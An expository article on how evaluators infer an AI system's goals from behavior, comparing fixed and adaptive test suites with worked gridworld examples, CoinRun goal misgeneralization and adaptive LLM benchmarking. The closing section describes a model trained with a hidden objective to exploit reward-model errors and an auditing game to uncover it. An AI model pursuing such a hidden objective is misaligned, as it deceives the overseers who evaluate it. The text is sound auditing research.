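# Adaptive and Fixed Behavioral Test Suites for Attributing Goals to AI Systems

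## Fixed, generated and adaptive ways to test for a goal

Behavioral goal attribution is the practice of inferring what an AI system pursues from what it does in test situations. An evaluator puts the system into a game, a simulated workplace or a conversation, records its behavior, and works out which of several candidate goals best explains it. Evaluators do this because developers choose a training signal, but the goal that results from training can differ from it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating goals and beliefs as descriptions that let an observer predict behavior. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold brings a shortage of food, and an observer who describes it that way can guess how it will act as the climate changes. Attributing a goal in this sense does not imply that the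 system has inner experience.

Evaluators differ in how they choose test scenarios. A fixed suite gives every system the same scenarios and number of trials, both set before testing. A generated suite uses a program to produce new scenarios on each run from a recorded specification. An adaptive suite selects what to present next based on the tested system's earlier answers. The field has not settled on one of these approaches, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that it has no established method for attributing goals reliably.

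### Why training behavior leaves several goals open

The standard illustration comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to study how well agents that learn from reward cope with levels they have never seen. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it to study goals in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's capabilities carry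 over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

Nobody could have seen this coming by watching the agent in training, because getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end called for the same moves and earned the same reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put the point formally. Their example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so that "go to the corner" can stand in for "go to the cheese". Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect in a level $\theta$ under the goal $R$. A level is non-distinguishing for the intended goal $R$ and the stand-in $\tilde R$ when

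$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, when every best way of reaching the corner is also a best way of reaching the cheese. In such a maze a perfect corner-seeker never does anything that a perfect cheese-seeker would not do.

Usually many more than two goals fit the same behavior. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behavior, and that a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal. An evaluator therefore can't rule out every alternative, but can list the goals worth worrying about. The evaluator can look for these in the training situations, since a rival goal survives training by coinciding with the reward. Changing the training levels changes the list. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued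 the coin much more reliably once they had placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, an agent whose training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

Even a test in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior is easy to misread. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and then ran their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. They attributed the remaining difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Individual levels supported this explanation. In one, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand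 wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. A success rate is therefore little evidence of a goal unless it is compared with the rate that a rival goal would have produced.

### From a goal to a probability

This comparison requires goal hypotheses, which are candidate goals stated precisely enough to give a probability for each behavior in each scenario. A scenario is one test situation, and a trial is one run of the system in it. "It wants coins" is not precise enough, because the evaluator still has to specify how often a coin-seeker misses a coin and what it does when there are no coins.

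Those probabilities depend on the system's skill and beliefs as well as its goal. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, move through grids drawn in text towards a marked square. The task stayed the same, but the share of optimal moves fell steadily as the grids grew and the walls multiplied, so a wrong turn in a large maze is poor evidence against a goal. To show the role of beliefs, Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI system that has learned the exact effect of every treatment on its patients, and ask what it would do for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. They construct two internal models of the world that agree on everything observed so far but favor opposite treatments in the new case, even though the system's goal is the same under both. A goal hypothesis therefore has to include assumptions about what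 the system can do and what it believes, and a test result is evidence about the goal and those assumptions together.

Once each hypothesis gives probabilities, the rest is Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the recorded behavior under it, read as a function of the hypothesis. The prior is the probability that the evaluator gave the hypothesis before the trial, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. For a goal hypothesis $g$ and a recorded behavior $x$,

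$$P(g \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(x \mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

If trials are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihoods multiply. Langosco and colleagues use the same rule with reward functions as the hypotheses. The hypotheses need not be goals in the usual sense. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) applies the rule to short computer programs that a language model writes as guesses about another agent's behavior, and weights each program by the probability it gives to all of the agent's actions so far.

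### A gridworld agent with four candidate goals

A small invented case makes the arithmetic concrete, and the later sections return to it. Developers train an agent to walk about a rectangular grid, a "gridworld". In every training grid a gold coin lies at the right-hand wall, and the agent starts nearer to that wall than to any other. It learns to walk to the coin. Four goal hypotheses fit this record equally well:

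- A: it pursues coins.
- B: it pursues gold things.
- C: it pursues the right-hand wall.
- D: it pursues the nearest wall.

The evaluator has three scenarios. In Scenario 1, a gold coin lies in the open, far from the direct path to any wall, and the evaluator records whether the agent reaches the coin or a wall first. In Scenario 2, two equally short routes lead to the right-hand wall, which is also the nearest wall. A silver coin lies on one route and a gold ring on the other. In Scenario 3, the agent starts closer to the left-hand end of a bare corridor, and the evaluator records whether it first moves right or left. When one outcome fits the agent's goal better than the other, the agent produces that outcome 90% of the time. Otherwise, the two outcomes are equally likely.

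| Scenario | Recorded answer | A (coins) | B (gold things) | C (right-hand wall) | D (nearest wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coin, rather than a wall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | silver coin, rather than gold ring | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | right, rather than left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the evaluator starts with no preference, each hypothesis has a prior of 0.25. The evaluator runs one trial of Scenario 1, and the agent takes the coin. Prior times likelihood is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for A and for B, and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for C and for D. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.5, gives a posterior of 45% each for A (coins) and B (gold things), and 5% each for C (right-hand wall) and D (nearest wall). If the evaluator had instead watched one more training grid, the posterior would have stayed at 25% each, because all four hypotheses give the agent's walk to the coin the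 same probability there, which is the problem in CoinRun.

How strongly a collected coin supports one goal over another depends on where the coin is placed. In Scenario 1, a wall-seeker hits the coin one time in ten, so a collected coin favors A over C by nine to one. In the randomized CoinRun levels of Armstrong and colleagues, the program that only moved right hit the coin 55.5% of the time. If a coin-seeker succeeded in 90% of those levels, one collected coin would favor it over that program by only about 1.6 to one.

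Real systems are less tidy than this table, which affects how far anyone should trust a posterior. One assumption is that a wall-seeker splits evenly between the two routes in Scenario 2. Arghal and colleagues built almost the same situation, with two equally short paths to the goal square and a useless key on one of them, and their agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If C and D took the silver coin that often, the later figures would shift by a few points. The evaluator also can't count on identifying a goal with certainty. Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which well-chosen experiments could in principle do so: the environment is fully observable, the agent maximizes its reward perfectly and carries its goal perfectly into new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

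The posterior also covers only the hypotheses on the list, so even if an agent moved at random, the probabilities of A, B, C and D would still add up to 100%. Langosco and colleagues guarded against this in a gridworld by adding the hypothesis that the agent has no goal and merely follows some fixed policy. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that kept walking to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for one that had memorized a single route and got stuck elsewhere. They concede that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

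### What can adapt

The update above did not depend on why the evaluator chose Scenario 1. Whether an evaluator can ignore that reason in other cases depends on certain conditions. An evaluator can base choices on the system's answers at four points in testing, and may do so at any combination of these points.

The finest-grained choice is the wording of the next turn. Tests of language models often run as conversations in which an auditor model (an AI model that plays the other party) writes each message based on the tested system's last reply. Another AI model, the judge, then scores the transcript, and that score is recorded as the answer. The gridworld agent doesn't converse, so the nearest equivalent would be to move the coin while the agent is walking towards it.

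A selection rule can also choose the next scenario based on the record so far. After the coin in Scenario 1, A and B are at 45% each, and a trial of Scenario 2 can separate them. If the agent takes the silver coin, A (coins) rises to 81% and B (gold things) falls to 9%, with C and D still at 5% each. With the 67% lean that Arghal and colleagues' key result suggests, A would reach 78%. A trial of Scenario 3 would leave A and B at 45% each whichever way the agent moved, since neither a coin-seeker nor a gold-seeker cares about bare walls. A selection rule that uses the posterior will therefore pick Scenario 2, while a fixed suite with one trial of each scenario runs both.

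Researchers can follow a selection rule without writing it down. After the coin's position was randomized, the CoinRun agent's behavior fitted two goals, moving right and moving to the end wall. The wall was a plausible goal because the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to it. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right, through the wall, every time. This is about as strong as behavioral evidence can be that the goal was moving right rather than reaching the wall. But the test only made sense for an agent that had already run past the coin, so a team auditing a different agent might have had no reason to build it.

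A stopping rule determines when testing ends. It can be fixed, such as "stop after three trials", or it can depend on the results so far. Under the rule "stop when one hypothesis reaches 80%", the gridworld test above ends after its second trial, with A at 81%. If the agent had taken the coin in Scenario 1 and then done something less clear-cut, the test would have continued. In conversation tests, a rule that depends on the results can also end a single trial. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool whose test conversations end when the behavior under study appears or when the allowed number of turns runs out.

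The slowest kind of adaptation happens between one system and the next. Evaluators read the transcripts of earlier models, drop scenarios that didn't work, and write new ones. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update of a testing tool, the developers revised the old scenario instructions after reading transcripts and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. Every model in the next round gets the same scenarios, so the suite is fixed for those models. But anyone comparing them with last year's models is using scenarios that earlier answers helped shape. The distinction between fixed and adaptive is less clear when the new model is a retrained version of the old one.

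### Fixed in one respect, adaptive in another

The "driver's test" of Brown and colleagues is at the fixed end of the scale. It is one short set of questions that a human can put to any agent to check whether its values match the human's. Brown and colleagues contrast it with methods that learn an agent's reward function by tailoring questions to that agent, which belong at the adaptive end.

A generated suite need not be adaptive, because its scenarios can be written without using anything the tested system has done. The original CoinRun program builds each level from a seed, a number that determines all its random choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. An evaluator who draws a thousand seeds in advance has a suite that is both generated and fixed. When a language model writes the scenarios, the specification determines much less about them. Two runs of Bloom from the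 same configuration file can yield different scenarios, although the tool also has a mode that repeats prompts word for word.

Most current tools for testing language models mix fixed, generated and adaptive methods. The first version of Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) used a fixed list of 111 starting instructions for every model, with an auditor model improvising and adapting each conversation from there. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* generates the starting instructions and uses the same kind of auditor. According to *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, evaluators commonly keep the tested model's scaffolding (the software around the model) constant, because repeats of a scenario are hard to compare when the auditor invents new data, user replies and scaffolding on every run.

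The gridworld evaluator can also mix these designs. She might fix the three grids in advance but let the agent's answers decide their order and the number of trials. A colleague might run exactly one trial of each scenario in a set order but generate new grids on every run from a written recipe. Both would have specified their tests before meeting the agent. The colleague's test would give two agents with identical dispositions the same sequence of scenarios, on grids that differ in detail. The first evaluator's test might give them different sequences, because one chance slip in Scenario 1 can change which trials follow.

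## How many trials adaptive selection saves

### Nine trials against six

One trial of each gridworld scenario leaves a good deal of doubt, since a single slip by the agent can point to the wrong goal. For a firmer answer, the evaluator can repeat each scenario three times and take whichever outcome comes up at least twice. At 90% reliability per trial, the majority of three trials matches the agent's goal with probability

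$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

Scenario 1 separates the object-seekers, A (coins) and B (gold things), from the wall-seekers, C (right-hand wall) and D (nearest wall). Scenario 2 separates A from B, and Scenario 3 separates C from D. A fixed suite has to include all three scenarios, because nobody knows beforehand whether Scenario 2 or Scenario 3 will matter, so it takes nine trials. An adaptive suite runs Scenario 1 and then, depending on the majority result, only Scenario 2 or Scenario 3, so it takes six trials. In both designs, the evaluator names the right goal when both relevant majorities are correct, which happens with probability 0.972², or about 0.945. Adaptive selection therefore gives the same accuracy with a third fewer trials.

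With three trials per scenario, the fixed suite's three extra answers do not improve its accuracy, even if the evaluator compares the likelihoods of all nine answers instead of counting majorities. The extra answers count most against the majority rule's choice when Scenario 1 splits two to one for the coin, Scenario 2 also splits two to one, and the agent goes right in all three trials of Scenario 3. The split in Scenario 1 then favors an object-seeker by nine to one, while the other six answers favor C over the better of A and B by nine to one. The two sides tie exactly, so the majority rule loses nothing by ignoring Scenario 3. With five trials per scenario, a unanimous result in Scenario 3 can overturn a narrow one in Scenario 1, and comparing likelihoods raises the fixed suite's accuracy from 98.3% to 98.6%.

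The fixed suite would also not be accurate enough with fewer trials. The best way to divide eight trials is four of Scenario 1, three of either Scenario 2 or Scenario 3, and one of the other. Even with the likelihood rule, this division averages only 92.1% over the four goals.

A stopping rule saves trials whether or not the evaluator also uses a selection rule. If the first two trials of a scenario agree, the third can't change the majority, so the evaluator can skip it without losing accuracy. In a scenario that bears on the agent's goal, the first two trials agree 82% of the time, so the evaluator needs 2.18 trials on average. In the scenario that doesn't, the agent moves at random and the average is 2.5. An evaluator who runs all three scenarios with this rule uses 6.86 trials on average, and one who also skips the irrelevant scenario uses 4.36.

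### When the saving vanishes and when it grows

The saving depends on which scenarios the evaluator starts with. Suppose she builds a Scenario 4, a corridor with a silver coin at the right-hand end and a gold ring at the left-hand end, with the agent starting closer to the left. Coin-seekers and agents that want the right-hand wall go right, while gold-seekers and agents that want the nearest wall go left. Scenario 4 therefore separates A and C from B and D, with the usual 90% reliability.

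Scenarios 1 and 4 together identify all four goals. Three trials of each make a fixed suite of six trials with an accuracy of 0.945, the same as the adaptive suite. Adaptive selection adds nothing here, because Scenario 4 is the right next test whatever Scenario 1 shows. The earlier comparison showed a saving because it tested coins and walls in separate grids, when one grid could have covered both. The drawback of the combined grid is that a move to the right in Scenario 4 can't be interpreted until Scenario 1 has shown whether the agent cares about objects or walls. An agent with a goal off the list, such as silver things, would also be mistaken for a coin-seeker.

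Adaptive selection saves more trials as the list of goals grows, if each scenario still splits only one group of goals. For example, each of the four goals could come in two versions, so that B becomes "gold things of any size" and "large gold things only", and likewise for the others. One scenario splits the eight goals into two groups of four, two more split those into pairs, and four more split the pairs. A fixed suite needs all seven scenarios, while an adaptive suite needs only three because it runs only the scenario that splits the group still remaining after each result.

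| Candidate goals | Scenarios, fixed | Scenarios, adaptive | Trials at three per scenario | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 against 6 | 0.945 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 21 against 9 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 45 against 12 | 0.893 |

In principle, three well-built scenarios could distinguish eight goals, as Scenarios 1 and 4 do for four. Each would have to separate four goals from the other four, with a different grouping each time. Such scenarios are hard to design even in a grid, and harder still when the candidates are a language model's goals and differ in subtle ways. So part of what adaptive selection saves is effort in designing tests, and an evaluator who has already put in that effort has less to gain from it.

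### Two hypotheses and three

These counts come from one small case. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) works out more generally how quickly the chance of a wrong answer falls as trials add up, for an observer who picks one of a finite set of measurements at each step. Here the measurements are scenarios, and trials must be independent under each goal hypothesis. A system that starts afresh each time can meet that condition, but one that remembers the previous trial may not.

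In a good design, the probability of error after $n$ trials shrinks roughly like $e^{-\beta n}$. The number $\beta$ is the error exponent, and a larger exponent means fewer trials for the same reliability. For two hypotheses and one scenario repeated throughout, the exponent is the Chernoff information, a measure of how far apart the two sets of predictions are. If hypotheses $i$ and $j$ give outcome $y$ of scenario $u$ the probabilities $p_i^u(y)$ and $p_j^u(y)$, it is

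$$C(p_i^u, p_j^u) = \max_{0 \le s \le 1} \; -\log \sum_y p_i^u(y)^s \, p_j^u(y)^{1-s}.$$

The information one trial gives for telling two hypotheses apart is zero when they predict the same thing. For A against C, it is 0.51 in Scenario 1, where they predict 90% and 10%, and 0.11 in Scenario 2, where they predict 90% and 50%. One trial of Scenario 1 therefore does as much to distinguish a coin-seeker from an agent that wants the right-hand wall as four to five trials of Scenario 2.

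Nitinawarat and colleagues proved that with two hypotheses and a number of trials set in advance, no adaptive rule can beat the largest Chernoff information among the available scenarios. The evaluator reaches that limit by repeating the best scenario. If A and C were the only candidates, she should run Scenario 1 every time and ignore the answers until the end. Adaptive selection could still make a small difference in a short test, because the result concerns the rate as $n$ grows, but it brings no lasting advantage when there are only two goals to tell apart.

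The result is different with three hypotheses, as their example shows. An event happens at one of three places, each with its own sensor, and the observer can read one sensor at a time. A sensor typically gives one reading if the event is at its place and the opposite reading if it isn't, and in either case it errs with probability $\epsilon$. In a gridworld version, the three candidate goals would be coins, rings and keys, and each of three scenarios would offer just one of these objects. The agent would approach the object 90% of the time if it wants it and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

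The best fixed plan divides the trials equally. To tell coins from rings, the coin scenario and the ring scenario help but the key scenario doesn't, so two-thirds of the trials bear on any given pair, and the exponent is

$$\beta_{\text{fixed}} = -\tfrac{2}{3}\log\left(2\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}\right).$$

The adaptive rule always tests the object that currently looks most likely to be the goal, because that scenario separates the leading candidate from both of its rivals. Its exponent is at least

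$$-\log\left(\epsilon^{1/3}(1-\epsilon)^{2/3} + \epsilon^{2/3}(1-\epsilon)^{1/3}\right),$$

which is larger for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and one half. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the fixed plan has an exponent of 0.34 and the adaptive rule at least 0.45. No rule can exceed 0.51. Adaptive selection therefore saves between about 23% and 33% of the trials in the long run. Exact answers beyond such examples are scarce. Nitinawarat and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the best adaptive exponent and call its exact value a hard problem even for three hypotheses.

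If the evaluator may stop once the evidence is strong enough, adaptive selection has more to offer. The relevant measure is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p\|p') = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$, the average evidence per trial for a true hypothesis $p$ against a rival $p'$. Nitinawarat and colleagues extended a test that the statistician Herman Chernoff had proposed. At each step it finds the most likely hypothesis so far and draws the next scenario at random, with weights $q(u)$ that best separate this leader from its closest rival. It stops when the leader's likelihood exceeds the runner-up's by a set factor. If the true hypothesis is $i$ and the error probability $\alpha$ is small, the expected number of trials is about

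$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\max_q \min_{j \ne i} \sum_u q(u)\, D(p_i^u \| p_j^u)},$$

and no test with comparably small errors can do better in the limit.

For the original three gridworld scenarios, the formula tells the evaluator to draw Scenario 1 about 44% of the time and Scenario 2 about 56% while A is in the lead, and never to draw Scenario 3. Each trial then yields 0.98 units of evidence against the closest rival. The best fixed mixture has to work for all four goals, so it gives 20% of the trials to Scenario 1 and 40% to each of the others, and yields 0.70 units per trial. Adaptive selection therefore saves about 28% of the trials, close to the one-third saving from the majority rule. The test also has to include an occasional trial of a randomly chosen scenario, because Scenario 1 doesn't separate A from B and the guarantee for Chernoff's original test holds only when every scenario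 separates every pair of hypotheses.

Under such a stopping rule, adaptive selection can save trials even when there are only two hypotheses. The divergence isn't symmetric, so the scenario that best confirms A against C may differ from the one that best confirms C against A, and which one to run depends on which hypothesis the evidence so far favors.

### The adaptivity gap

Computer scientists measure the worst-case advantage of adaptive selection with the adaptivity gap, the ratio between what the best adaptive and best non-adaptive strategies achieve in the problem where the two are furthest apart. A small gap would guarantee that the best fixed suite never does much worse than the best adaptive one.

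Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, proved a small gap for a chooser who learns what each item is worth only after picking it, as when placing sensors that may turn out to be broken. In their setting, adding an item never lowers the total value, and each item adds less the more the chooser already has (a property called submodularity). Under limits such as "at most $k$ items", the gap is exactly $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, so a fixed selection can always achieve at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive one. Hellerstein, Kletenik and Lin (2015), in *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization*, found another bound for items with two possible states. If $\tau$ is the smallest probability of any state of any item, the gap is at most $1/\tau$, which is 2 when both states are always equally likely. Their bound applies to any limit on testing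 that doesn't depend on the results, so it doesn't cover rules such as "stop when one hypothesis reaches 80%".

Both proofs assume that the items are independent, so that knowing the state of one sensor doesn't change the probabilities for the next. Tests for a goal generally aren't independent, because the same goal affects all the answers. The original three gridworld scenarios are independent if the evaluator runs each of them once and starts with equal priors. For example, after a coin in Scenario 1, the silver coin in Scenario 2 still has a 50% chance. Repeating a scenario makes the trials dependent. A coin in the first trial of Scenario 1 raises the chance of a coin in the second from 50% to 82%. Some single trials of different scenarios are also dependent, since a silver coin in Scenario 2 raises the chance of a move to the right in Scenario 4 from 50% to 66%. The 63% guarantee therefore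 doesn't generally apply to suites of goal tests.

The bounds compare how much value a fixed and an adaptive strategy get from the same budget. An evaluator may instead need a given level of confidence and want to know how many trials it takes to reach it. Here the gap between the two strategies can be very large. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give an example with a threshold hidden somewhere among $n$ positions on a line. Asking about a position reveals on which side of the threshold it lies. A binary search starts in the middle, discards half the line each time, and finds the threshold in a number of questions proportional to $\log n$. Any fixed order of questions takes at least $n/8$ on average, so the ratio between the two grows in proportion to $n/\log n$.

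Suppose a gridworld agent goes for a coin only if the coin lies within a certain number of steps, and the evaluator wants to find that number among 100 distances. If the agent always follows this rule, a binary search takes at most seven trials. A fixed suite that always finds the answer must test all 100 distances, because leaving out any one makes two neighboring thresholds indistinguishable. An evaluator who only needs to know the threshold to within ten steps could use a fixed suite of about ten trials.

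Golovin and Krause also studied the rule most people would try first, which is to ask the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. They showed that the average number of questions it needs to identify the right hypothesis is at most $(\ln(1/p_{\min})+1)^2$ times the best possible, where $p_{\min}$ is the prior of the least likely hypothesis. The proof allows for dependent answers but assumes they are error-free. For eight equally likely goals the factor is about 9.5, which is too loose to show whether the rule is good enough for a short list. The bound becomes informative when there are thousands of hypotheses and asking every question is impractical.

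### Checking one goal is cheaper than finding an unknown one

Often the evaluator only wants to know whether the agent has the intended goal, not which goal it has. If the intended goal is A (coins), Scenario 3 is never needed, and three trials each of Scenarios 1 and 2 make a complete fixed test. The agent passes if the majority result in each scenario matches what a coin-seeker would do, but a fail doesn't show which other goal the agent has. A coin-seeker passes 94.5% of the time, a gold-seeker 2.7%, and either kind of wall-seeker 1.4%. The fixed test uses six trials, the same as the earlier adaptive test, and adaptive selection can save trials here only by stopping after an agent fails Scenario 1.

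Brown and colleagues, whose "driver's test" puts the same questions to every agent, worked out how short such a test can be. They call an agent aligned with a human if every course of action that is best by the agent's reward is also best by the human's. Their main construction assumes that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features of a situation, such as the color of a square. Let $w$ be the list of weights in the human's reward and $w'$ the agent's. For each state $s$, let $a$ be an action that is best for the human and $b$ one that isn't. Write $\Phi(s,a)$ for the features that lie ahead if the agent takes $a$ and afterwards acts as the human would want, with later features counting for less. The agent is aligned if

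$$w' \cdot \left(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\right) > 0$$

for every such combination of $s$, $a$ and $b$. Each inequality confines $w'$ to one side of a plane, called a half-space, and the whole test checks that $w'$ lies in the region where all the half-spaces overlap. Many of the inequalities follow from others, and a standard optimization method removes the redundant ones.

The remaining test can be very short. One of their grids has a green target square worth 50 points, white squares that subtract 1 point each, and blue water squares that subtract 50. Two questions, each asking which of two paths the agent prefers, are enough to verify any agent on this grid. The first checks that the agent would rather go to the green square than cross more white ones, and the second checks that it prefers white squares to water.

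They also proved that a tester who can build any environment and see everything the agent would do in it needs only two environments to check whether the agent's behavior comes within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best possible by the human's reward. The result holds across all environments with the same states and reward, even if their actions and dynamics differ. This fixed test needs two environments regardless of the number of states, but learning the agent's reward function takes more. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that a learner who chooses environments adaptively can determine the reward to within $\epsilon$ using a number of environments proportional to $\log|S| + \log(1/\epsilon)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

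Each of those two queries reveals the agent's complete policy, meaning its choice in every state. An evaluator who can only watch the agent would need at least one observation per state to learn as much. The method also requires a perfectly rational agent, one that always chooses the best action for some reward function. The gridworld agent would not qualify, because it slips 10% of the time. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible when testers can only see individual actions, because an agent that chose correctly once in a given state might choose differently the next time. They instead use rules of thumb for picking states, and these accept some misaligned agents.

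The researchers built tests for a simulated driving task from preferences between pairs of trajectories. When a computer with a known reward function supplied the preferences, the best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy, and one of these used six of the 100 available questions. A pilot study with preferences from real people reached 72%. This drop in accuracy matters for language models because their intended goals exist mainly as human judgments and written instructions. Still, for language models too, the disadvantage of a fixed suite relative to an adaptive one is likely to shrink as the question gets narrower.

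### Measured savings in tests of ability

The best measurements of what adaptive testing saves on language models come from tests of ability, where the evaluator asks how well a model answers questions rather than what it wants. These tests borrow from the adaptive exams that schools and licensing boards give to people. Item response theory, the statistical model behind them, describes each test-taker by an ability $\theta$ and each question by a difficulty $b$. In its simplest form the probability of a correct answer is

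$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $a$ sets how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The information that a question provides about $\theta$ is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is largest when the test-taker has an even chance of getting it right. An adaptive test estimates the ability after each answer and then picks the most informative question for that estimate, so strong models skip the easy questions and weak ones skip the hard questions.

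Two studies of language models report that adaptive tests used only about 1% of the available questions. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the medical knowledge of 38 models with a bank of 2,815 exam questions, whose difficulty they knew from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The adaptive test used 1.3% of the bank, or roughly 37 questions per model, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, present ATLAS, a system that uses the recorded answers of more than 3,000 models and stops when its estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday situations continue, it used 41 of 5,600 questions.

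Most of that saving comes from not running the whole benchmark, which a fixed subset can do too. Li and colleagues also tested 100 questions drawn at random, and converted the ability estimates from both methods into predicted scores on the full benchmark. On HellaSwag, the average error was 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS with 41 questions and 2.4 for the random 100. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it was 2.3 points for ATLAS with 48 questions and 2.1 for the random set. On the commonsense benchmark WinoGrande, it was 4.8 points for ATLAS with 70 questions and 4.9 for the random set. Adaptive selection therefore used between 30% and 59% fewer questions than the random subset for about the same error in the score. Its advantage was larger on the ability scale, with an average error of 0.064 against 0.103 on TruthfulQA. But that error is measured against the ability that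 the same statistical model calculates from the full set of questions, so the comparison favors methods that share the model's assumptions.

The most relevant comparison is in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026), which gave three methods the same budget of about 2% of a benchmark's items. The methods were an adaptive test, a fixed subset of the items that had best separated earlier models, and a random sample. Each was used to rank four unfamiliar models, and the ranking was compared with the full benchmark's using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. Over nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, the adaptive test averaged 0.75, the fixed subset 0.71 and the random sample 0.62. The adaptive test and the fixed subset each won on four of the nine combinations. Most of the improvement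 over random testing came from knowing which items were informative, which an evaluator can learn from earlier models before testing a new one.

The fixed subset did worse when the new models differed from the ones used to choose it. In a second experiment, Balkır and colleagues measured item difficulty on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other developers. The adaptive test averaged 0.76 and the fixed subset 0.63. The subset scored perfectly on five combinations, but on both TruthfulQA measures it tended to rank the new models in reverse order (−0.27 and −0.33), and nothing in its results revealed the error. The adaptive test scored 0.57 and 0.87 on those measures. A goal suite written around the failures of last year's models could have the same problem.

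The 2% figure leaves out calibration, which requires running many models on every item. Balkır and colleagues estimate that adaptive testing makes up for this extra work after about 70 evaluations on a dataset. They also found that stopping early saved 32% of the items and lowered $\tau$ by 0.03, compared with an adaptive test that gave every model the same number of items. An adaptive test can also bias the estimates it reports, and a count of saved items doesn't show this bias.

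The savings may differ for goals. Ability is a position on a line, like the threshold in Golovin and Krause's example, and each answer moves the estimate up or down. Candidate goals form an unordered list, and a scenario may provide strong evidence about two of them and none about the rest. Ability tests also have good estimates of how informative each item is, based on recorded results from thousands of models. No comparable record exists for goals, since evaluators rarely know for certain what any trained model is pursuing.

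### Planted goals

One way around that last problem is to train a model to have a particular goal and ask investigators who don't know the goal to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of auditing game at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model, choosing each step based on what they had already found.

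Three of the four teams uncovered the objective, but they could examine the model's internals and training data, so their success is little evidence about adaptive behavioral testing by itself. The fourth team came closest to testing behavior alone, since it could only converse with the model, and it failed. No team used a fixed suite, so we can't tell from the game how many trials adaptive selection saved, or whether it saved any.

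Every count above assumes that the true goal is on the evaluator's list. Pleasing reward models is an unusual goal, and a suite written in advance by someone who hadn't thought of it would have had no scenario designed to reveal it. The team that planted the goal could write tests for it directly, and used them to confirm that the model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. An investigator who starts without the right hypothesis has to use early answers to think of it, and calculations that assume a complete list of goals leave out the trials this takes. Anyone with a set of planted-goal models could compare fixed and adaptive testing by writing a fixed suite before seeing the models, giving it the same number of trials as the adaptive investigators, and counting how often each method leads to the right goal.

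## When the way tests were chosen can be ignored

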